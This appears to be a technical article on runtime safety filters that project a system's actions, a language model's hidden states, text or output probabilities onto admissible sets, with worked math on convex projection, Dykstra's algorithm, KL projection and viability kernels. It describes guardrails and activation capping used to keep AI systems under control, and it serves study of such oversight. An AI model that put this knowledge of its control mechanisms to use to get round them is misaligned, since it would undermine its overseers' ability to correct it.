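# Runtime control of AI systems by projection onto admissible states

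## What does it mean to project a running AI system onto admissible states?

Runtime control by projection keeps an AI system within limits while it operates, without retraining it. Designers decide which actions, internal states or outputs to allow at a given moment, and these make up the admissible set. Separate software replaces anything the system produces outside this set with the nearest member of the set, and leaves everything else unchanged. Control engineers developed the idea for aircraft, cars and robots. Researchers have since applied it to language models, where it may correct a vector of numbers inside the network or a sentence about to reach a user.

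### The correction loop

Suppose an electric motor's controller sends a command for 120% of rated power. The motor's limit is 100%, so the admissible set is every command from 0 to 100%, and the closest of these to 120% is 100%. A module between the controller and the motor replaces the 120% command with 100%. A sensor measures the resulting speed, and the controller uses that reading to compute its next command. If that command is 80%, the module passes it to the motor unchanged.

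*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this loop. The module, called a safety filter, takes in the system's current state and the nominal action, which is whatever the controller proposes before any correction. It aims first to keep the state within its constraints and then, as far as that allows, to return an action as close as possible to the nominal one. The simplest building block is clamping. For a command *u* that must lie between −1 and 1, the output is max(−1, min(1, *u*)), which is the motor example in other units.

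The motor is an unusually easy case because its limit never changes. In most applications the admissible set depends on the situation, so the filter has to recompute it at every step and account for what could happen later. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe a car moving fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating for another moment causes no collision in that moment, but it can leave the car unable to brake in time. A filter that checked only for present collisions would allow the acceleration.

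The filter is appealing in large part because it requires little information about the controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. This matters when the controller is a large neural network that nobody can verify directly. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that with a perfect filter, designers could optimise the controller for its task alone, since no command it issued could cause a failure. They add that nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest, and that real filters sacrifice some freedom of action, robustness or speed.

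### Actions, hidden states and outputs

A filter can correct an action sent to the world, a hidden state inside a network, or an output such as text. The amount of control this gives differs greatly among the three.

A filter for a physical system projects the action rather than the state, because the controller can change the state only through its actions. If a car has slid off the road, its position is inadmissible, and a computer can find the nearest point on the tarmac in microseconds. But only steering, throttle and brakes can move the car there, and they do so gradually, through the car's own dynamics. MathWorks' *Assurance Mechanisms*, a documentation page for control-design software, describes the usual workaround for constraints on quantities that the controller does not directly set, in which the designer rewrites them as constraints on the control action. This rewriting takes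 work, and it cannot give the controller influence that it lacks. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the constraint against hitting the wall, but no available command can prevent the collision.

A language model computes a hidden state, which is a vector of activations, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Software running the model can overwrite that vector before the next layer uses it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this with activation capping, a method based on a direction in activation space associated with the model's default assistant character. If a hidden state's component along that direction is below a chosen floor, capping raises the component to the floor. Otherwise, it leaves the hidden state unchanged. Because the software changes the vector directly and does not have to act through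 the system's dynamics, the corrected vector is in the admissible set immediately.

However, this control is complete only at the edited layer. Later layers compute from the corrected vector and may undo or distort the change. *The Assistant Axis* reports that capping had to act on several layers at once to produce useful effects. Overwriting a hidden state also gives no comparable control over things outside the network, such as a user's beliefs or bank balance. Bajcsy and Fisac divide the state of a human–AI interaction into the state of the world, the AI's internal state and the human's internal state, and the AI can directly access only its own.

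Text falls between hidden states and actions. Software can rewrite a sentence as freely as a hidden state before it leaves the system, but after that the sentence is an action like any other. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child asking a chatbot for help with preparing food. Seemingly harmless advice to take a bowl may lead the child to put a metal one in the microwave, so a filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

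*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) models how an AI agent's text leads to consequences. A mapping turns text such as "steer left" into a physical action, such as a turning rate, and only the physical action changes the world. When the AI merely advises a human driver, the physical action is whatever the driver then does with the wheel, so a filter on the advice controls the car even less directly than a filter on the steering command. The paper therefore defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or a bank balance below the cost of living, rather than by forbidden words.

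They also object to refusal, the most common correction in language models. A refusal is admissible in nearly any chat, but when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, producing no steering command can itself cause the crash. So whether "do nothing" belongs in the admissible set depends on the state of the world, as it does for a robot.

### Staying inside and coming back

Researchers in runtime control often promise to "stabilise" a system, which can refer to two different guarantees. The first is that a system that starts in the admissible set never leaves it. Control theorists call this forward invariance, and most safety filters are designed to provide it. The second is recovery, where a system outside the set returns to it.

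A system that stays in a set once inside will not necessarily return to it from outside, just as a fence that keeps sheep in a field also keeps a stray sheep out. Recovery does imply staying inside under the strong definition in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025). The paper calls a set asymptotically stable if the system's distance from it stays below a bound that depends on the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. Under this definition, a system that starts at distance zero must remain at distance zero. Some methods provide both properties. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the functions that many safety filters use to limit their actions, states that the safe set can also attract the system from a region around it.

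Attraction may still be too slow to be useful. In *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that most control barrier functions are designed for systems that start inside the safe set, although random events or hazards missing from the model can leave a system outside it. The usual extension moves the system towards the set ever more slowly. For example, a robot that starts one metre outside the boundary and halves its remaining distance every second is half a metre away after one second and a quarter of a metre away after two, but it never arrives. Li and colleagues instead aim past the boundary. If the target is a line one metre inside, the same robot starts two metres from its target and covers one metre in the first second, which brings it to the boundary.

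Weak motors can make even this impossible, so Li and colleagues also derive conditions on the margin and the rate of approach that keep the motor limits from conflicting with the recovery. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) addresses a stricter problem, in which the system must be back at a time the designer sets in advance.

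Some tasks don't require a system to stay within the admissible states at all times. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) considers vehicles that can measure their own position only in certain regions. Such a vehicle may leave a region as long as it returns regularly.

Neither guarantee ensures that the system completes its task. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot in a static room can avoid collisions forever by never moving. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Those cars stayed in their safe set but did not reach their destinations.

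Hsu and colleagues add that safety and stability are distinct properties and that neither implies the other in general. They use stability to mean that a system settles at a resting point. A heater that overshoots to 30 degrees before settling at 20 is stable in that sense, but unsafe if the limit is 25. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that stability implies safety, but they mean the stability of the safe set itself.

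In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) found that recent machine-learning work mostly uses "stability" in another sense, to describe how a model behaves when the data change between training and use, with no dynamics involved. *The Assistant Axis* describes capping as stabilising a persona, but the cap guarantees only where certain hidden states lie at the edited layers. Experiments are needed to show whether the model then stays in character through a long conversation.

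### Two meanings of "projection"

"Projection" also has two meanings, and this causes more confusion because the same papers use both. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction of interest points along the first axis. Papers on language models often call the number 3 the "projection" of the hidden state onto that direction. This projection is a measurement, and taking it does not change the hidden state.

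Now suppose the designer admits only hidden states whose first number is at least 5. The nearest admissible state to (3, 4) is (5, 4). This is the sense of projection that matters for control, because the result is a complete hidden state, and replacing the old state with it changes what the model computes next. The two uses of projection are related, since the reading 3 also gives the point nearest to (3, 4) on the line through the chosen direction, which is (3, 0).

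*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses "projection" for a number, which is easy to confuse with projection onto a set. It reports a "negative projection" for a language when the model's average hidden state in that language lies below the cap. This number is the average hidden state's value along the axis, minus the cap. From here on, "projection" means the operation that sends a point to the nearest point of a set, and the value along an axis is called the "component along a direction".

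### One family, many names

"Projection onto admissible states" describes a family of methods from different schools of research, whose inventors often did not know of one another. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers in many fields have independently reinvented the approach, and Hsu and colleagues blame differences in terminology and background for the fragmentation. Most of the names below come from these two reviews, MathWorks, and Pandya and colleagues.

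| Term used here | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Safety filter | run time assurance, active set invariance filter, constraint enforcement, assurance mechanism, sandboxing, shield, guardrail |
| Source of the nominal action | primary, advanced, baseline, unverified or complex controller; task policy |
| Backup controller | recovery, reversionary, verified or safety controller; fallback policy |

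A method's name is a poor guide to whether it projects. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) calls its method a shield, which elsewhere usually means something that blocks or replaces an action, but the method is a projection because it computes the nearest torque that satisfies one linear inequality. Conversely, many safety filters do not project. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) sorts existing filters into action projection and action replacement, in which a prepared safe action takes over whenever the nominal one fails the check. The guardrail of Pandya and colleagues is a form of replacement, since it substitutes the action of a separately trained safety policy, which need not resemble the agent's proposed action.

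Closely related methods can differ in how they choose the input to apply. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that all depend on a known emergency manoeuvre. One of them, the backup control barrier function, uses the manoeuvre only to determine which inputs are admissible, then applies the admissible input closest to the nominal one. Another, model predictive shielding, either passes the nominal input or executes the manoeuvre.

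### Which set, which distance, and what if the set is empty?

Any method in the family has to settle these three things, and its guarantees are only as good as the answers.

The choice of set comes first, because projection returns the nearest point in the set even if the set is wrong. In the motor example, the manufacturer supplies the set. Elsewhere, people calculate it from a model of the system or estimate it from data, and estimates can be wrong or fail to carry over to other settings. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the peak harm that would follow an action, and admits actions whose predicted harm is below a threshold by some margin, so any error in the prediction is also an error in the set. For activation capping, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

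Distance is easy to measure when the action is a single number. But a car has both steering and brakes, so someone must decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a given pressure on the brake pedal. That weighting can determine whether the filter makes the car swerve or slow down. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) argues that ordinary straight-line distance can be a poor choice near the boundary of the safe set, where most corrections happen, and proposes a weighting that varies with the state. Distance is even harder to define for text, because adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning.

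Finally, there may be no admissible point to project onto, as for the car two feet from the wall. Published methods handle this in quite different ways:

- Hobbs and colleagues include an algorithm that hands control to a backup controller whenever the optimisation has no solution.
- Hsu and colleagues mention filters that plan several steps ahead and can fall back on the last plan that did satisfy the constraints.
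- *FAITH* has no separate recovery controller. Its filter gives priority to actions with lower predicted peak harm, even when none of them meets the threshold.
- *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) concerns software that estimates a system's state from its sensors. When no admissible correction exists, the method keeps the nominal setting and reports that it can offer no certificate.

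A backup controller preserves the safety guarantee only if someone has shown that it works from the state in which it takes over. Choosing the least harmful action keeps the system running but gives no guarantee for that step. Keeping the nominal value and raising an alarm makes the loss of the guarantee visible, but this helps only if a person or another component can act on the alarm in time.

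## Which mathematical operations count as projections?

The projection of a point *x* onto a set C, written P_C(x), is the point *y* in C that minimizes the distance ‖x − y‖. Unless a designer chooses otherwise, this is ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

In a simple example, two motors share a supply of 2 kilowatts. A controller requests 3 kilowatts for the first motor and 1 for the second, so the nominal action is the point (3, 1). The admissible set contains every pair (x₁, x₂) with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The request exceeds the supply by 2 kilowatts. Taking all 2 from the first motor would move the point a squared distance of 4, while taking 1 from each moves it a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. No other split gives a smaller distance, so the projection is (2, 0).

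### What a closed convex set guarantees

A nearest point exists whenever the set is non-empty and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. If the rule were "strictly less than 2 kilowatts", no admissible point would be nearest to (3, 1), because another admissible point would always be slightly closer. Adding the boundary to the set fixes this without changing the distance to the set, as Noferini and Poloni (2026) show in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, a survey of nearest-point problems.

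The nearest point is unique if the set is also convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If two points in a convex set tied for nearest, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be closer than either. Conversely, if every point has a unique nearest point in a closed set, the set is convex. For a running system, existence means that the filter always has something to send, and uniqueness means that it needs no tie-breaking rule.

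An inner-product condition identifies the nearest point. A point *p* in a convex set C is the projection of *x* exactly when

⟨x − p, y − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in C.

The brackets denote the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results), which is negative when two directions form an obtuse angle. The direction from *p* back to the original request *x* therefore makes a right or obtuse angle with the direction from *p* to any other admissible point *y*. If the angle were acute, a short step from *p* towards *y* would stay in the set and end closer to *x*. For the motors, *x* − *p* is (1, 1), and its inner product with *y* − *p* is y₁ + y₂ − 2, which is never positive when *y* is within budget. Engineers can use this condition to check a solver's answer with a separate, much simpler program.

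Projection is also idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, because a point already in C is its own nearest point. The filter therefore leaves admissible requests unchanged, and a backup copy run after it has no further effect.

Finally, projection onto a closed convex set is non-expansive, so it never moves two points further apart:

‖P_C(x) − P_C(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

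If the request changes from (3, 1) to (3, 1.4), the output changes from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.2). The input moved by 0.4 and the output by about 0.28. Small errors in a controller's output are therefore no larger after the filter than before it. This holds only when the set is fixed. If the filter computes the set from a noisy sensor, the noise moves the set, and the inequality does not limit how much that changes the output.

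Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025) rely on non-expansiveness in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*. They combine a simple stabilising controller with a neural network that adds a signal to improve performance. They project the network's signal onto a box around zero, so the projected signal is never larger than the raw one. The stability proof uses this bound and holds for any network whose own response is stable, even if training stops early.

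A related inequality concerns accuracy. *Subspace methods for min-max problems* (2026) includes a short proof that, for every admissible point *z*,

‖P_C(x) − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − P_C(x)‖².

Projecting an inadmissible point brings it closer to every admissible point, including the best one, even if nobody knows which one that is. But if the ideal action is outside the admissible set, perhaps because the designer made the limits too strict, projection may move the system away from it.

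The improvement can also be negligible. In *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulate systems such as rivers and project the predicted state onto the feasible set at every time step, so the predictions can never leave that set. They state that this enforces the declared constraints but does not make the predictions accurate. On 29 calm days of real streamflow data, their model broke no constraints, but a rule that repeated the last reading predicted the flow as well or slightly better.

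### Formulas for common sets

For simple sets, a formula gives the nearest point, so the filter does not need to run an optimiser. In the table, *a* and A hold the coefficients of linear constraints, and Aᵀ is the transpose of A.

| Set | Nearest point to x | Example for x = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Box: lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ | min(max(xᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ) in each coordinate | each motor between 0 and 1.5: (1.5, 1) |
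| Ball with centre c and radius r | c + r(x − c)/‖x − c‖ if x is outside, otherwise x | radius 2 around (0, 0): (1.90, 0.63) |
| Half-space: a·y ≤ b | x − max(0, a·x − b) a/‖a‖² | y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2: (2, 0) |
| Affine subspace: Ay = b | x − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ax − b) | y₁ = y₂: (2, 2) |

The box formula clips each coordinate to its limits, just as the clamp does to a single command. The coordinates can be corrected independently because the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. In the half-space formula, a·x − b is the amount by which the request exceeds the limit. The filter removes exactly that excess by moving the request at right angles to the boundary, and the max(0, …) makes the correction zero when there is no excess. The affine formula applies to equality constraints, such as a requirement that both motors draw the same power, and it assumes that no row of A is a linear combination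 of the others.

Real systems usually have several limits at once. Finitely many linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b, enclose a shape with flat sides called a polytope. Projecting onto it is a quadratic program (QP):

minimise ‖y − x‖² subject to Ay ≤ b.

The projection onto a set defined by several inequalities generally has no simple formula, even when the projection for each inequality alone has one, so the filter computes it with a numerical solver.

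Now give each motor its own limit of 0 to 1.5 kilowatts, in addition to the shared budget of 2. The nearest admissible point to (3, 1) is (1.5, 0.5). The first motor runs at its own limit and the second gets what remains of the budget. To verify this without a solver, write the total correction, (3, 1) − (1.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5), as a sum of pushes from the limits that are in force:

(1.5, 0.5) = 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0).

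The vector (1, 1) points straight out through the budget limit, and (1, 0) points straight out through the first motor's limit. Both multipliers, 0.5 and 1, are non-negative, which is enough to satisfy the inner-product condition. The multipliers also help with diagnosis by showing which limits caused the correction and how much each contributed.

### Correcting one limit at a time

Applying the easy formulas in turn, instead of solving the QP, can give an admissible point that is not the nearest one. Projecting (3, 1) onto the budget gives (2, 0), and clipping that to the motors' own limits gives (1.5, 0), which leaves half a kilowatt unused and switches the second motor off unnecessarily. In the opposite order, clipping gives (1.5, 1) and the budget correction then gives (1.25, 0.75). Both results are admissible, but they are 1.80 and 1.77 from the original request, while the true projection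 is 1.58 away.

The first order gives the wrong result because the budget correction cut the second motor by 1 kilowatt to make room for 2 kilowatts on the first. Clipping then reduced the first motor to 1.5 kilowatts, which made part of that cut unnecessary, but nothing reversed it.

The method of alternating projections repeats the two corrections in turn. John von Neumann showed that it converges to the nearest point when the sets are subspaces, such as lines or planes through the origin. The same holds for lines and planes that don't pass through the origin, as long as they meet. The method may be slow, however. Noferini and Poloni give the factor by which the error shrinks in each round as cos²θ, where θ is the smallest non-zero angle between the subspaces. If two lines cross at 10 degrees, each round removes only about 3% of the error. For convex sets in general, the method still converges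 to a point in both sets, but usually not to the nearest one. In the motor example, it stops at (1.5, 0) after one round because that point satisfies every limit.

Richard Dykstra's 1983 algorithm fixes this by recording what each projection removes and adding it back before projecting onto the same set again. In the second round for the motors, it starts from (1.5, 0) and adds back the (1, 1) that the first budget projection removed, which gives (2.5, 1). Projecting onto the budget again gives (1.75, 0.25). The algorithm then adds back the (0.5, 0) that clipping removed and clips the result, (2.25, 0.25), to (1.5, 0.25).

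| Round | After budget projection | After clipping | Recorded budget cut | Recorded clipping cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1.75, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0) |
| 3 | (1.625, 0.375) | (1.5, 0.375) | (0.625, 0.625) | (0.875, 0) |
| Limit | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

The second motor regains half of its missing power each round. The recorded cuts converge to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), the same two pushes that verified the QP's answer. The algorithm also works for any finite number of closed convex sets that share a point. *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) notes that it needs only the projection onto each set separately.

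A system with a deadline has to be careful about when it stops this algorithm. Every clipped point in the table happens to be admissible, but the points after the budget projection break the first motor's limit until the algorithm converges. A worse problem is that the algorithm can stall for arbitrarily many rounds, as Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) show for a line and a square in *On Dykstra's algorithm*. By their formula, if the line is x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the square runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, a start at (−101, 102) keeps the algorithm at the corner (−1, 1) for 201 rounds before it begins to move towards the correct answer, (0, 1). That corner is not on the line, so a program that stopped once its numbers had stopped changing would return an inadmissible point. The filter should therefore check its result against every constraint before sending it.

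### The choice of distance

Straight-line distance treats a kilowatt taken from one motor as equal to a kilowatt taken from the other. If the second motor drives a cooling pump, the designer may prefer to protect it, and can do so by weighting the squared errors 1 and 4:

minimise (y₁ − 3)² + 4(y₂ − 1)² subject to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

The correction to each motor is now inversely proportional to its weight, so the first motor gives up four times as much as the second. Together they must give up 2 kilowatts, which makes the cuts 1.6 and 0.4 and the answer (1.4, 0.6). This also satisfies the individual limits of 1.5, so it is the nearest point in the full set under the new weighting. The request and the limits are the same as before, but the second motor gets 0.6 kilowatts where unweighted projection gave it 0.5. In general, for a weighting matrix W, the half-space formula becomes

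x − max(0, a·x − b) W⁻¹a/(aᵀW⁻¹a).

The guarantees of convexity still hold, but only in terms of the weighted distance. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) states uniqueness, the inner-product condition and non-expansiveness for any such weighting, using the weighted inner product and length. In ordinary distance, a weighted projection can amplify a change. If the request moves from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the weighted answer under the shared budget moves from (1.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 1.4), so a change of 1 kilowatt in the input produces a change of about 1.13 kilowatts in the output.

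Weighting can also determine where a system ends up. In *On the relationship between control barrier functions and projected dynamical systems*, Delimpaltadakis and Heemels (2023) simulate a system whose nominal controller brings it to rest at the origin. They then add a filter that makes the smallest safe correction, as measured by a chosen weighting, and run the system from the same starting point with two weightings. Both keep the system in the safe set. With a weighting derived from the stability analysis of the nominal controller, the system reaches the origin, but with the other it comes to rest on the boundary of the safe set, at about (−2.985, 2.777).

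With some distance measures, even a convex set can have more than one nearest point to a request. Suppose the designer adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares. Cutting the first motor by 2 kilowatts is then the same distance from the request as cutting each motor by 1, and so is every split in between. The filter would need an extra rule to choose among them. Without one, two solvers could return different actions for the same request.

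The choice of distance also affects how hard the projection is to compute. Noferini and Poloni give an example from data compression, where the task is to find the nearest matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Under ordinary distance, a standard decomposition solves this easily. When each entry has its own weight, the problem is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all large cases. Weights don't make projection onto a polytope NP-hard, because the weighted problem is still a QP.

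### Sets with gaps

Many admissible sets are not convex. A robot that must stay out of a circular zone can be on either side of it, but the line segment between two such positions may cross the zone. If a motor vibrates dangerously between 40% and 60% of its maximum speed, its admissible speeds are 0 to 40% and 60% to 100%. A request for 49.9% projects to 40%, and a request for 50.1% projects to 60%. A request for exactly 50% has two nearest points.

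For any closed set, the points with more than one nearest point in the set have zero volume, so a request drawn at random from a continuous distribution is almost never an exact tie. But requests near a tie also cause trouble. If a noisy controller's requests vary slightly around 50%, the filter will switch the motor back and forth between 40% and 60%, turning changes of 0.2 percentage points into changes of 20.

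*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) warns that projections onto non-convex sets can violate both the inner-product condition and non-expansiveness. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own software, which permits repairs such as switching to a value from an approved list. These repairs keep the state feasible, but the bound on how far errors can spread does not carry over to them.

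Non-convex sets are also harder to project onto. If the request is 55%, a solver that searches only near its current point may stop at 40%, because all the admissible speeds around it are further from the request, and miss 60%, which is closer. For some sets, even determining whether an admissible point exists is NP-hard. Designers can avoid these problems by keeping only a convex part of the set, such as speeds up to 40%, if the task doesn't need the rest.

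### Scaling towards an interior point

Another way to bring a point back into a set is to move it in a straight line towards a fixed interior point, called an anchor, until it reaches the boundary. With the full set of motor limits, the line from (3, 1) enters the set at (1.2, 0.8) if the anchor is (0.75, 0.75), and at about (1.33, 0.67) if the anchor is (0.5, 0.5). Neither is the nearest point in the set to (3, 1), which is (1.5, 0.5).

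In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) use the term "hard radial projection" for pulling an inadmissible point along a known line until it becomes admissible. The method is fast because the only unknown is how far to pull. Polytopes and balls have a formula for that distance, and other convex sets need only a search along the line. The output varies continuously with the input, and admissible points stay where they are. An engineer could therefore use the method as a safety filter, but it is not a projection in the strict sense because it generally moves inadmissible points farther than necessary.

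Schneider and Kuhn's soft-radial projection departs further from the definition. It moves every point towards the anchor, including admissible ones, so that all outputs lie strictly inside the set and no two inputs share an output. Nearest-point projection can give different inputs the same output. For example, (2.5, 0.5), (3, 1) and (4, 2) all project onto the budget limit at (2, 0). Distinct outputs help when a neural network is trained through the correction. As a filter on a running system, however, soft-radial projection would change requests that were already admissible, and applying it twice would change them again.

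### Projecting a velocity

If a system moves continuously, a designer can correct its velocity instead of its position. Let the two numbers now be the motors' current power levels, with the system at (1, 1), exactly on budget. The controller's command would raise them at 3 and 1 kilowatts per second. Any velocity with v₁ + v₂ > 0 would immediately exceed the budget. The remaining velocities, those with v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0, form the tangent cone at that point, the set of directions that do not lead straight out of the admissible set. The nearest of them to (3, 1) is (1, −1), so the system slides along the boundary, moving power from the second motor to the first while the total stays at 2.

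Mathematicians call a system that follows this rule a projected dynamical system. Inside the set it moves at its nominal velocity, and at the boundary it takes the nearest velocity in the tangent cone. Projecting the position after each short time step has nearly the same effect. After a tenth of a second at the nominal velocity, the motors would reach (1.3, 1.1), which projects to (1.1, 0.9), the same point a velocity of (1, −1) would have taken them to.

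The rule makes the velocity change abruptly at the boundary, which is a practical drawback. The system moves at (3, 1) just inside the budget and switches to (1, −1) on the boundary. Power levels set by software may be able to change that abruptly, but a heavy vehicle's velocity cannot. Control barrier functions soften the switch by restricting the velocity progressively as the system approaches the boundary. Delimpaltadakis and Heemels bound the difference between the two kinds of system and prove that it vanishes as the designer lets the restriction begin later and later, so the abrupt rule is the limiting case of the smoother one.

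### Projecting a probability distribution

A language model does not compute a single output. It computes a probability for each possible output, and software then picks one at random or takes the likeliest. To rule some outputs out, a designer can project the whole distribution *p* onto the distributions that give them zero probability. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

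KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs *y* that *q* can produce. It is zero when *q* and *p* are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because exchanging *q* and *p* generally changes its value.

Let A be the set of allowed outputs and p(A) their total probability under the model. Conditioning *p* on A means deleting everything outside A and dividing what remains by p(A), so that p(y|A) = p(y)/p(A). For any *q* that produces only allowed outputs, replacing p(y) by p(A) × p(y|A) in the definition gives

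KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y|A)) − log p(A) = KL(q‖p(·|A)) − log p(A).

The last term does not depend on *q*. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* conditioned on A. So this is the closest permitted distribution, and its divergence from *p* is −log p(A), the smallest possible. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same derivation for images, with an integral in place of the sum.

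For example, suppose a model gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the designer forbids the first. Conditioning gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, with a KL divergence from the original of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The second word remains one and a half times as likely as the third. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) counts it as a clear advantage that the conditioned distribution preserves the model's relative preferences among allowed outputs. Minimizing straight-line distance would instead add 0.25 to each of the two remaining words, giving 0.55 and 0.45, which would shift the odds towards the less likely one. Blocking forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest, a common way to constrain a model's text, is the same KL projection applied to one token at a time, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*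 (2026) points out.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the projected distribution from the original measures how far the constraint overrides the model. If the allowed outputs had 99% of the probability, the divergence is about 0.01, and if they had 1%, it is about 4.6. If they had none, no projection exists, because conditioning would require dividing by zero. Any single allowed output with zero probability also stays at zero, however desirable it is. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), which reconstructs melodies from Indian classical music, raises this problem for notes that the grammar permits but that are absent from the statistical model's training data. One remedy it mentions is smoothing, which gives every note a small positive probability before the projection.

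KL projection is idempotent, like projection onto a convex set, but it can be expansive, meaning that two distributions can end up further apart after projection. Suppose a model gives a forbidden word 98% and two allowed words 1% each. After conditioning on the allowed words, each has 50%. If the model had given them 1.9% and 0.1%, they would have 95% and 5%. A difference of 0.9 percentage points in each word's probability has grown to 45. When nearly all of a model's probability lies outside the allowed set, small errors in the probabilities inside it largely determine what the system does.

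## Which states can a system be kept in?

Suppose a car is travelling straight towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. A car braking from speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 400/10, or 40 metres. If the wall is 35 metres away, the car has not yet hit anything or broken any rule, but even with full braking it will reach the wall at about 7 metres per second. It could still have stopped a quarter of a second earlier, when the wall was 40 metres away.

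Hobbs and colleagues use the term "constraint set" for the states that break no rule at present. For the car these are the states with d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall. A filter should instead defend the smaller set

d ≥ v²/(2a),

which contains the states from which the car can still stop in time. At 35 metres from the wall, a car doing 18 metres per second is in this set and a car doing 20 is not.

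### Sets that the system can stay in

A set is controlled-invariant if every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, define this for a system that moves in steps, where f(x, u) is the state that follows state x under action u. A set S is controlled-invariant if

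for every x in S, there is an available u with f(x, u) in S.

A system can be kept in a set of states S indefinitely if every state in S has at least one action that leads to a state in S. One such action per state is enough, because the state it leads to also has one.

Unlike forward invariance, controlled invariance doesn't depend on which controller is in use. The car's set d ≥ v²/(2a) is controlled-invariant because braking can keep the car inside it, but the car will leave the set if the driver never brakes. A filter that searches all available actions can keep the system in a controlled-invariant set. A filter that can only switch to one backup controller needs a set that is forward-invariant under that controller.

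The viability kernel is the largest controlled-invariant set within the constraint set. A largest one exists because the union of controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, since each state can keep the action that held the system in its original set. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out that from any state outside the kernel, the system fails within a finite time whatever the controller does. No filter can therefore protect states outside the kernel.

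One way to find the kernel is to start with the constraint set, discard every state from which no action leads back into the set, and repeat with the states that remain. If the car brakes fully from 20 metres per second, it covers 17.5 metres in the first one-second step, then 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 metres in the next three.

| Rounds of elimination | Smallest distance still in the set at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
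| 0 | 0 m |
| 1 | 17.5 m |
| 2 | 30 m |
| 3 | 37.5 m |
| 4 | 40 m |
| 5 | 40 m |

Each round extends the check by one second. The car at 35 metres passes the first two rounds but fails the third, so stopping after two would give a set that is too large and counts that car as safe.

A designer who wants to be cautious can't shrink the set arbitrarily. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) notes that not every subset of the viable states and actions is a valid constraint. Suppose the car must stay at least 50 metres from the wall, at any speed up to 20 metres per second. Every state in this set is in the kernel, since the car needs at most 40 metres to stop. But a car that is exactly 50 metres away and moving towards the wall at 20 metres per second will leave the set even if it brakes fully, so the filter has no admissible action to project onto. The designer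 can avoid this by adding the margin to the stopping distance. The set d ≥ 10 + v²/(2a) is controlled-invariant, because full braking never uses up the extra 10 metres.

### Nagumo's condition

A system that moves continuously can leave a set only through its boundary, so it is enough to check the boundary. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the relevant result in 1942. Describe the set by a function h that is positive inside it, zero on the boundary and negative outside, and let f(x, u) now be the system's velocity. Nagumo's condition is

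∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

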